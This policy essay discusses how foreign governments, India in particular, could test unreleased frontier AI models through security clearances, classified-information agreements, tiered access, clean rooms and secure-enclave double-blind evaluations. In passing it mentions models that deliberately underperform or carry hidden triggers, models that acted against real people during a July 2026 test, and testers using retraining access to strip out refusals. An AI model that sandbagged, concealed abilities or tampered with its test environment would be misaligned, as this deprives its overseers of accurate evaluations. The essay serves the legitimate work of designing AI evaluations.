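A government grants a security clearance when it has investigated someone's background and decided to trust that person with secrets up to a certain level. Requiring clearances reduces the risk that a tester will sell a list of a model's weaknesses. A facility approval covers a building and the organisation that runs it. Inspectors check who can get in, how staff store files and whether the computers are secure, which makes theft by outsiders harder.

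In a security-of-information agreement, two governments each promise to protect the other's classified information as well as the other would, and each relies on the other to vet its own people. They also have to match their classification levels. India has four and the United States has three, so their agreement pairs India's lowest level, "Restricted", with a variant of the American "Confidential".

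Together, these tools address uneven security among testers and partly make up for the lack of legal agreements. A recent inspection would help a developer tell a careful institute from a careless one. Government inspectors could also enter a ministry that would never admit an American company's auditors.

But a clearance is not evidence that someone can test a model well or contain it. Models acted against real people during AISI's tests in July 2026, and they would have done the same if all staff had held the highest clearance.

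These tools also don't oblige the owner of a secret to share it. Britain and the United States have had a general security agreement since 14 April 1961, and a later treaty published by the UK Government cites it as the standard for handling classified material. Despite this agreement, AISI lost access to new models in September 2026.

### What India and the United States have signed

India already has such an agreement with the United States, the General Security of Military Information Agreement of 17 January 2002. It took 15 years to negotiate, according to *The U.S.-India Defense Relationship* (Rosen and Jackson, 2017), a study done under a US government contract.

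Under the agreement between the United States and India, published in the United Nations' treaty series, India must give an assurance before an American official shares classified information. It must confirm that the recipient has the right clearance, needs the information for official work and will protect it. Nobody is entitled to the information by rank or clearance alone. India may not use it for another purpose or pass it to a third country without written consent.

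If India loses a secret, or suspects that it has, it must tell the United States immediately, investigate, and report what it has done to prevent a repeat. Security officials from each country may visit the other to compare procedures. Before a contractor receives secret information, the government must approve its premises and clear the relevant staff. The government must then inspect the site periodically. If India's AI safety institute spread secret work across six universities, it would probably need six such approvals.

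The 2002 agreement covered India's defence ministry and state-owned defence companies but not private industry (Rediff, 2021). The United States wanted private companies included. According to Business Standard's *US wants security pact for sharing technology with India's private sector*, a Pentagon official at a December 2017 meeting in New Delhi showed photographs documenting China's theft of American fighter and drone designs to explain why Indian companies should accept secrecy obligations.

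India and the United States signed the Industrial Security Annex on 18 December 2019 (Thapar 2019, *India-US 2+2 Dialogue*). India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, hoped it would allow the "smooth transfer of classified technology and information" between private companies (The Hindu). Yet in October 2021 officials were still working out how companies would exchange classified information, and had only agreed in principle to set up a joint working group (The Hindu). The group was to support a "roadmap" for putting the annex into effect (Janes).

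### Would an unreleased model count as a secret?

The 2002 agreement protects only "classified military information". Article 3 defines this as information that the US Defense Department or India's defence ministry produced, commissioned or controls, and that needs protection for reasons of national security. The information can take almost any form, including equipment and technology, so a file of model weights could qualify. Most commercial models don't meet the definition, however, because companies made them for their own customers rather than for either defence ministry.

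Test results are a harder case. The NSA, which decides what models the June executive order covers, is part of the Defense Department, so its classified assessment of a model would seem to meet the definition. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so its report on the same model might not, even if it were equally secret.

| Item | Would the 2002 agreement protect it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial model awaiting release | No | A company made it for its customers |
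| Classified model built for the Pentagon | Yes | The Defense Department commissioned it |
| NSA's classified assessment of a model | Probably | The NSA is part of the Defense Department |
| CAISI's classified test results | Probably not | CAISI is part of the Commerce Department |
| Developer's confidential test report | No | It is a trade secret and not a classified document |

The 2019 annex does not seem to close this gap. It extends to private companies, but the joint statement Thapar quotes still limits it to classified military information. An Indian testing company could hold every approval in the annex and still have no right under it to see the next version of Claude.

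Like the American agreement, India's agreement with Japan has a narrow scope. The text published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan protects "defence-related information" that carries a security classification, so the Indian and Japanese AI safety institutes could not rely on it to exchange findings about fraud, for example.

The US government could try to close the gap by classifying a model. American classification rules have long applied only to information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, so the model would first have to meet one of those conditions. Classification would also prevent the developer from selling the model to the public a few weeks later. Classifying test results makes more sense, because they can stay secret after the model goes on sale.

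A company's trade secrets get some protection when they are part of classified information, because the 2002 agreement requires the recipient to respect patents, copyrights and trade secrets attached to that information. But the agreement is between two governments, and its text gives a company no way to enforce it. If a ministry leaked Anthropic's training methods, Anthropic would have to ask the US government to complain.

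### Two occasions when Washington widened the circle

Countries have moved into more trusted groups before. On 3 August 2018, the US Commerce Department put India in the favoured tier of Strategic Trade Authorization, a licence exception that lets exporters send many sensitive goods without applying for a licence each time. India was the 37th country to join the tier (Federal Register, 2018). The law firm Hughes Hubbard writes in *U.S. Elevates India to Strategic Trade Authorization Tier 1 Status* (2018) that the change gave India the same benefits under the exception as America's closest allies.

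The preparation took years. The White House's *US-India Joint Declaration on Defense Cooperation* (2013) backed India's membership of the four international groups that coordinate export controls on weapons and related technology. The United States named India a "Major Defense Partner" in June 2016. India joined its first group later that month, a second in December 2017 and a third in January 2018. It was still outside the fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, when the Commerce Department promoted it, almost five years after the declaration and just over two years after it became a Major Defense Partner.

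India's progress depended largely on showing that it would keep sensitive goods from others. A country seeking AI models could make a similar case by prosecuting people who steal model weights and stopping local companies from distilling American models without permission. This would be slow, but the country could start before any developer agreed to share a model.

Britain and Australia received a larger concession in 2024, covering weapons and military services as well as goods with civilian uses. An American law of December 2023 told the State Department to exempt them from most defence-export licensing if they met two conditions. Each needed export controls comparable to the American ones and a comparable exemption for transfers to the United States, as Crowell's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Amendments to Implement the AUKUS Exemption* explains. (AUKUS is the three countries' defence partnership,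 announced in 2021.)

The Commerce Department eased its own rules for the two countries in April 2024. The State Department certified on 15 August that both had comparable controls, according to Sidley's *US State Department Publishes DDTC Rule* (2024), and the department's exemption took effect on 1 September. The legal process took about eight months, but it built on decades of sharing secrets.

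Even then, the US Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) limits the exemption to "authorized users". British and Australian organisations need approval from both their own government and the American one. One commenter on the proposed rule called the second check counterproductive, but the department kept it. Anyone with access to a defence item needs authorisation, and this can include the freight company that handles it. A separate list excludes the most sensitive technology from the exemption.

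More than 700 British and Australian organisations had joined by December 2025, when the US Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) finalised the rule. This arrangement could suit AI testing. The United States could approve particular institutes in advance, let them query unreleased models without a new licence each time, and put model weights on the excluded list.

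However, neither precedent protected these countries in June 2026. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic covered Indian, British and Australian users, even though India's favoured status comes from the same export regulations the department used. A general privilege offers little protection if an official can override it by letter the same evening.

### What a testing agreement would need

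An agreement on model testing would have to involve the developer, its home government and the government that wants to test. Anthropic, for example, cannot promise India that the Commerce Department will never intervene, and the department does not normally decide which unreleased models Anthropic shares. A contract with the developer for each model, linked to a standing agreement between the governments, might therefore work better than a single document.

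The 2002 agreement supplies much of the wording, but it would need a new definition of what it protects. The table shows a possible minimum.

| Clause | Minimum content | What the 2002 agreement offers |
|---|---|---|
| Named staff | A list of vetted testers and advance notice of changes | Clearance, need to know and a register at each site |
| Permitted tests | Model version, depth of access, types of test and dates; no training on the outputs | No use beyond the stated purpose |
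| Sharing | Named agencies only, with an exception for urgent warnings | Written consent before sharing with a third country |
| Breach notice | Immediate notice of a leak, or of a model acting outside the test | Immediate notice of a loss, then an investigation and report |
| Liability | Who pays for a leak or for damage during a test, and who settles disputes | Nothing |
| Withdrawal | Notice, written reasons and a right of appeal | 90 days' notice to end the agreement, but no duty to supply anything |

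Sharing within one government needs particular care. The 2002 agreement restricts who may see a secret and why, but its rule on written consent concerns third countries. A developer would want to know whether testers could pass a newly discovered flaw to a regulator, which might fine the company, or to a spy agency, which might exploit the flaw. The exception for warnings is just as important to the testing government, because without it the government might find a danger to hospitals and not be allowed to tell them.

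Liability is harder to settle, because a foreign state might refuse to pay. The parties could agree on arbitration and a cap on damages, but the developer's most practical remedy would be to suspend access. The liability clause should also cover harm to outsiders. If a model attacks someone's software during a test, the victim needs to know whether to claim from the institute that ran the test or the company that built the model.

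The documents published in 2025 and 2026 contain parts of this agreement. Hurel and colleagues' contract terms come closest to it in covering staff, permitted use and breach notice, but they are meant for private testers. The June executive order leaves its confidentiality rules to the unpublished framework, and Australia's memorandum with Anthropic binds neither side.

India and the United States have also signed broader documents. The US Department of War's *Framework for the U.S.-India Major Defense Partnership* (2025) summarises a ten-year plan that includes protecting classified information better, working together on AI and reviewing export restrictions. The two countries also plan to share testing facilities, but only for defence equipment. The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 covers semiconductors, minerals, energy and manufacturing, according to Outlook India's *India Joins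 US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Officials could use either document as a reason to begin talks on model testing, but they would still have to negotiate the terms.

India has asked most openly for a clause protecting it from sudden withdrawal. On 25 June, Krishnan told ANI, "We can't have abrupt cutoffs" (*India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability*, 2026). India wanted to replace ad hoc use with a predictable framework. Five days later, Indian government sources said the United States was still working through its approvals and wanted some restrictions before AI spread widely, according to ANI's *US-India AI Talks* (2026).

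The United States would be unlikely to give up its power to act in an emergency, and it described the events of June as one. An agreement could still limit the damage by requiring the Commerce Department to give its reasons in writing, name an official who would hear an appeal within days, and let testers keep using the results they already had. Outside an emergency, 30 days' notice would let an institute finish most tests.

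### Who would be left out

Requiring clearances would exclude many capable testers. Academics may not want a government to investigate their private lives or approve their publications, and foreign researchers often cannot get a clearance. Losing these testers would be a bigger problem for AI institutes than for a defence ministry, because the institutes are already short of engineers.

An institute could reduce the problem by clearing only the people who need it. University researchers could design a test and try it on a model that anyone can download, and a small cleared team could then run it on the unreleased one. But the researchers would not see how the new model behaved, so they might miss something they would have noticed by watching. Rules on nationality can also be flexible. The American exemption lets British and Australian citizens who also hold another nationality handle classified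 defence items if they have a clearance equivalent to the American "Secret" or higher.

Secrecy could also keep findings from the people they are meant to protect. A hospital cannot fix a weakness if its technicians are not allowed to read about it, and outside scientists cannot check a classified result for mistakes. The agreement could set a date after launch by which the institute must publish a summary, leaving out only the details that would help an attacker. AISI published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after the model's release, so an institute can have confidential early access and still publish later. Classified results would be harder to publish, which is a good reason to classify as few as possible.

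Clearances also favour countries that Washington already trusts. India's promotion in 2018 shows that a country without a mutual defence treaty can join them, but it took years of diplomacy and a government able to run a serious export-control system. Even close allies can be left out. One commenter on the 2024 rule asked the State Department to treat Canada like Britain and Australia, and another proposed easier onward transfers to NATO and Five Eyes countries. The department declined, saying that Congress had not included Canada in the exemption for Britain and Australia (Canada has a separate one) and had not intended the faster procedures to cover onward transfers.

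A poorer country might do better to spend its money on fixing vulnerable computers than on vetting staff and securing a building. Regional partners could share one approved site, though each government would then have to trust its neighbours with the findings.

India may also have reservations. Critics there argued that earlier defence agreements with the United States would compromise India's independent foreign policy. Rosen and Jackson reply that Indonesia and South Africa signed similar agreements and remained non-aligned. That answers the fear of being quietly drawn into an alliance, but a testing agreement would impose a more specific restriction. If Indian testers found a flaw that threatened Kenya's payment system, a strict ban on sharing with third countries would require them to ask permission before warning Kenya.

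Rosen and Jackson also recommend keeping negotiations at a suitable working level, because the United States usually treats such agreements as routine and high-level talks made them politically contentious in India. The advice suits model testing, where much of the work is agreeing on logins, records and test dates. But speed matters far more than it did in 2002. Anthropic released three successors to Mythos Preview in the seven months after announcing it, so an agreement that took even two years to negotiate would come too late for several generations of models.

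## Testing a model without handing it over

Clearances and secrecy agreements make a foreign tester easier to trust. A developer can also design a test so that the tester holds less that could leak. With the least access, a foreign government receives only the results of another government's tests. With a little more, it writes tests that the developer or a trusted institute runs. It can also query the model directly through the developer's servers. With the most access, its staff work with the model under supervision, in a guarded room or on a protected computer.

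An invented example shows how these arrangements differ. Before a model is released, an Indian team wants to know how well the model could find flaws in the software that moves money between India's banks. The team has the code and a list of 40 flaws that engineers have found in it, 30 of which they have fixed. The other ten are still in the live system, so anyone who obtained the list could use them to attack it.

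| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who sees the questions | Who sees the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another government's results | Developer | Testing government; developer if it keeps logs | The same; the foreign government gets a summary |
| Tests run on its behalf | Developer | Foreign government, whoever runs the test, and usually the developer | Whoever runs the test; the foreign government gets scores or transcripts |
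| Remote questioning | Developer | Foreign government; developer if it looks | Both |
| Guarded room | Developer | Foreign team; developer if it monitors the machines | Both |
| Protected computer | Developer, which loads an encrypted copy | Foreign team | Whoever the two sides agree on |

### Reading another government's results

If AISI tests the model and sends India a summary, the developer doesn't have to show its model to anyone new, and India doesn't have to reveal anything about its banks. Other governments want this kind of help. After AISI evaluated Mythos in April 2026, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries were keen to learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

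The Indian team would learn whether the model can break into a well-defended network and perhaps which kinds of weakness it exploits. The team could then look for those weaknesses in the payment system. But it wouldn't learn whether the model can find the ten open flaws, because AISI has never seen the code.

The team would also have to judge how much to rely on other people's work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a scale for this in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want independent auditors to check developers' safety and security claims using confidential information, and to state how much confidence each audit justifies.

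An audit at the lowest of the four levels lasts from a few weeks to a few months. The auditors query several versions of a model and largely take the company's statements on trust. They can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests but may miss those that take skill to bring out. At the second level, auditors spend months with grey-box access, interview staff, repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one on sale. They would probably notice careless work but not a secret training run.

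The third level requires white-box access over several years and should expose most concealment. The fourth is meant to work even if a company is actively trying to deceive its auditors, and it might be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Brundage and colleagues say neither is feasible yet.

They also warn that auditors can assess a model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusions about the company. A developer may run an internal version with fewer safeguards, or loosen a filter after the audit. India could therefore receive an accurate report on one version of a model while its banks faced attacks that used another.

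The proposal is based on current AI assessments and on experience in other industries, such as financial auditing, but nobody has tried the two highest levels on an AI company. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the higher levels. At $600,000 each, eight lowest-level audits would use roughly the whole annual budget of Australia's institute, which makes sharing results attractive for small countries.

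### Tests that someone else runs

To learn about its own software, the Indian team could write a test and ask AISI to run it. The team would send its questions and scoring rules, and AISI would put the questions to the model and send back the scores or the full transcripts.

But AISI would have to read the questions. If they contained the real code, a foreign institute would have details of ten ways into India's payment system. The developer could also see the questions if AISI accessed the model through the developer's servers. A sensible team would instead send a stand-in program with a similar design and only the 30 flaws that engineers have already fixed.

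If the model found 24 of those 30 flaws, the team might expect it to find about eight of the ten open ones. That estimate assumes the open flaws are equally hard to find. If they are harder, the model might find only two or three, and the team could not check without sending the real code.

The score would also depend on AISI's skill at prompting the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) warns that a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model can do. Testers may need to reword the prompt several times, and should record each change so that others can judge whether the test was fair. The guidance covers tests that software can grade automatically and leaves out most problems specific to testing agents, which matter for cyberattacks.

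India is not a member of the network but has some contact with institutes that are. The Indian Institute of Technology Madras was a partner in a regional testing challenge, according to *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations*, published by IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) suggests using a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This would require no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. India might not consider AISI neutral enough to hold its payment code, given the institute's links with British intelligence.

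### Questions sent to the developer's servers

Most outside testers now question models through a login to the developer's servers. With this access, the Indian team could follow up a surprising answer within minutes instead of writing to London, and it could ask the developer for help. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily contact with both institutes during critical phases of their work.

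How much the team learned would depend on what the login allowed. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access for testing dangerous abilities. Each level sets how deeply testers can access the model, how much background information they get, and how long they have.

The lowest level is black-box access, but testers get more than a customer would. They can query versions of the model that weren't trained to refuse requests, read the model's reasoning and switch off its filters. They have at least 20 working days for testing. The middle level adds the probabilities the model assigns to each word and lets testers retrain the model on their own data. The highest level is white-box access, with details of the training data and more than 20 working days.

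Charnock and colleagues explain that testers who can only question a model may never set off a hidden trigger, because nobody can try every possible prompt. They may also mistake a model that underperforms on purpose for a weak one. In research on models with public weights, testers who manipulated the internals found harmful abilities that questioning had not revealed.

The argument for deeper access is therefore strong, but much of the evidence comes from open-weight models. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box testing on a closed model. They based their access levels on published reports, existing standards and conversations with experts. They acknowledge that developers may privately give more access than the public record shows.

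They are too relaxed about the middle level of access, which they consider unlikely to pose significant security risks. It lets testers retrain the model, which Hurel and colleagues rate as the most dangerous kind of access. A tester could train away the model's refusals and then misuse it without holding the weights. A developer could let a new institute see the model's output probabilities but not retrain it, although Charnock and colleagues point out that even probabilities can reveal details of a model's design.

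The recommended 20 working days of testing would also be hard to get. AISI and another evaluator had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November 2026. Testers with less than three weeks usually have to rely on tests they already have. But if India had to wait for a full 30-day American review before starting its own four weeks of testing, the developer would need a nearly finished model about two months before release.

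Remote questioning would not let the Indian team use its real code safely either, and the answers might be even more sensitive than the questions. If the model found a 41st flaw that no engineer knew about, a description of it could be in an American company's logs before the Indian team had read it.

### When the questions are secret too

Most discussion of outside testing is about protecting the developer. Bucknall and colleagues argue that testers need protection as well, for two reasons.

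A developer may train its model on the test questions, deliberately or by accident, and so spoil the test. This has probably happened often with public tests. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found evidence of leaked test questions in the training of about half of 31 models. Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and cut pollution only during the test. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place, so it wouldn't need to detect one this way.

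The other reason is national security. A good question about cyberattacks may reveal a weakness that a government has found in its own networks or in someone else's. A developer can promise not to record such questions, but the tester cannot check whether it has kept that promise. For a similar reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions rather than their fully private set.

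Developers also have good reasons to look at the questions. They want to check that testers keep to the agreed limits, and they may be able to improve the test. After an early audit by the organisation now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer could instead tell testers more about the model. That would help with a badly designed test but would not stop a tester from misusing the access.

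### Working in a guarded room

When one company considers buying another, its advisers often review the target's secrets in a "clean room", a closed physical or digital space, and stay out of decisions where those secrets would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI auditors. Testers could work at the developer's offices or on locked computers that the developer supplies and monitors. The weights would stay where they are, and the developer could check everything the testers took away.

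This suits white-box testing, which would be risky to allow over an ordinary connection. The Indian team could examine the model's internals for signs that it was hiding an ability. But the team would have to put its payment code on the developer's machines, so it would again have reason to bring the stand-in.

Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may also limit what foreign nationals can see. Showing an Indian engineer details of the model's design could count as a "deemed export", even in an American office.

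### A computer that neither side can look into

Hurel and colleagues recommend guarding weights in a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer. An enclave can also hide a tester's questions, even from whoever runs the machine. Its security depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into the chip. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key. It also signs a digital fingerprint of the software running in the enclave, so before sending a file, an outsider can check what the enclave will do with it.

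Trask and colleagues turn this into a test in which neither side sees the other's secrets. One side rents the machine and starts the enclave, and can switch it off but can't look inside. Both sides check the fingerprint. The developer then uploads the model in encrypted form, and the tester uploads its questions. Each side reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved. It then sends the results to whoever they have chosen and shuts down.

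The code may contain secrets, so either side can black out parts of it. The hidden parts must use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

If this worked as intended, the Indian team could use its real code and all 40 flaws. It would learn which of the ten open flaws the model could find, and might discover new ones. The developer would see neither the code nor the answers, but it would be relying on the enclave to protect its weights.

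AISI and Anthropic staff tried an early version of this approach in 2024 with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a rehearsal that used nothing secret. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test was five rows from a public set of biology questions. The whole process took 28 minutes, including just over one minute of computing. People spent the rest of the time writing, discussing and approving the code. Anthropic could read AISI's code but not its questions, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). AISI could see the model's architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real test.

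The first tests with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let two outside organisations test a Gemini model this way. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, used unpublished questions on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Neither organisation could see the weights, and Google could see neither the questions nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

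This is good evidence that a government institute can put secret questions to a company's secret model. But the pilots used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that was already on sale, so they did not involve pre-release access. *Double Blind Evals* was also written mostly by people who work for Google or OpenMined, which built the system.

### What the protection costs, and where it is weak

Published costs vary widely. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed version of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost with the uncompressed model on an ordinary AI chip. Most of the difference came from using general-purpose processors, while the enclave itself roughly doubled the cost.

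Newer AI chips have this protection built in. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that it slows a model with eight billion parameters by under 7% on these chips, and one with 70 billion by almost nothing. Trask and colleagues cite a similar figure from the chipmaker Nvidia but did not measure it in their own pilots. They consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing power. A charitable funder recommended $10.9 million over two years for OpenMined to develop the method, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*.

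Model size is a harder problem. The Gemini pilots used one Nvidia chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but a one-terabyte model would need at least 13 such chips just to fit in memory. The enclave would have to cover all of the chips and the connections between them, and the timing of messages between chips might reveal something about the model's design. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a trusted result from one chip may not give auditors enough information about a model that runs on many.

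The Indian government would probably worry most about whom it had to trust. An enclave is secure as long as the cloud company and the chipmaker do not work together to break it. In the Gemini pilots, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the enclave's fingerprint. Some of its code was closed to inspection because rewriting it would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this arrangement, but a government with ten open flaws in its payment system should ask for a different cloud company and verify the fingerprint itself.

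Even then, researchers keep finding ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which result to trust. But this gives a thief more enclaves to attack, and breaking any one of them is enough to expose the secrets.

The pilots also covered only a model's answers to prompts. In a test like Zero Energy, a model acts on a network for hours, but an enclave has to block or tightly restrict outgoing connections, so India would have to put a simulated payment network inside the enclave too. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave might one day help contain a model by halting a test if the model tampered with its surroundings. That would be valuable after the incidents of July 2026, but nobody has shown that it works.

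NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards. A common standard could save each new institute from negotiating the whole procedure from scratch.

### Copying, misuse and refusal

A tester who receives a model's full answers can use them for distillation. An enclave makes this harder to detect, because the developer can no longer watch for suspicious patterns of questions, as Hurel and colleagues want it to. The developer could limit the number of answers instead. If the Indian team tried each of its 40 flaws 50 times, it would need 2,000 answers, just over 1% of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. A limit of that size would make copying much less worthwhile, though a few thousand well-chosen answers could still help train another model.

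A stricter enclave could release only the final score, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes. Copying would then be almost impossible, but the Indian team would lose most of the information it wanted. It might learn that the model had found 33 of the 40 flaws, but not which ones, and it would not see any new flaws the model had discovered.

Hiding the test questions from the developer also makes it easier for a dishonest tester to misuse the model. Someone on the testing team could upload software used by another country's banks and ask the model how to break into it. The developer would have approved the code that runs the test, but couldn't see whose software was being tested. An intermediary that could read the questions might notice, but India would then have to show it the payment code. The two sides have to decide which risk worries them more, and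 a developer will probably not accept hidden questions from a government it barely knows.

No technical design can overcome a refusal by the developer or its home government. Anthropic had taken part in the 2024 enclave trial with AISI, yet it withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, as *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) also reports. The White House could make the same request to withhold a model from India, whether access was through a login, a visit to a guarded room or an enclave. Moving the enclave to India might make permission harder to get, because American officials might treat sending even encrypted weights there as an export. If India were shut out but AISI were not, India could still ask Britain for its results.
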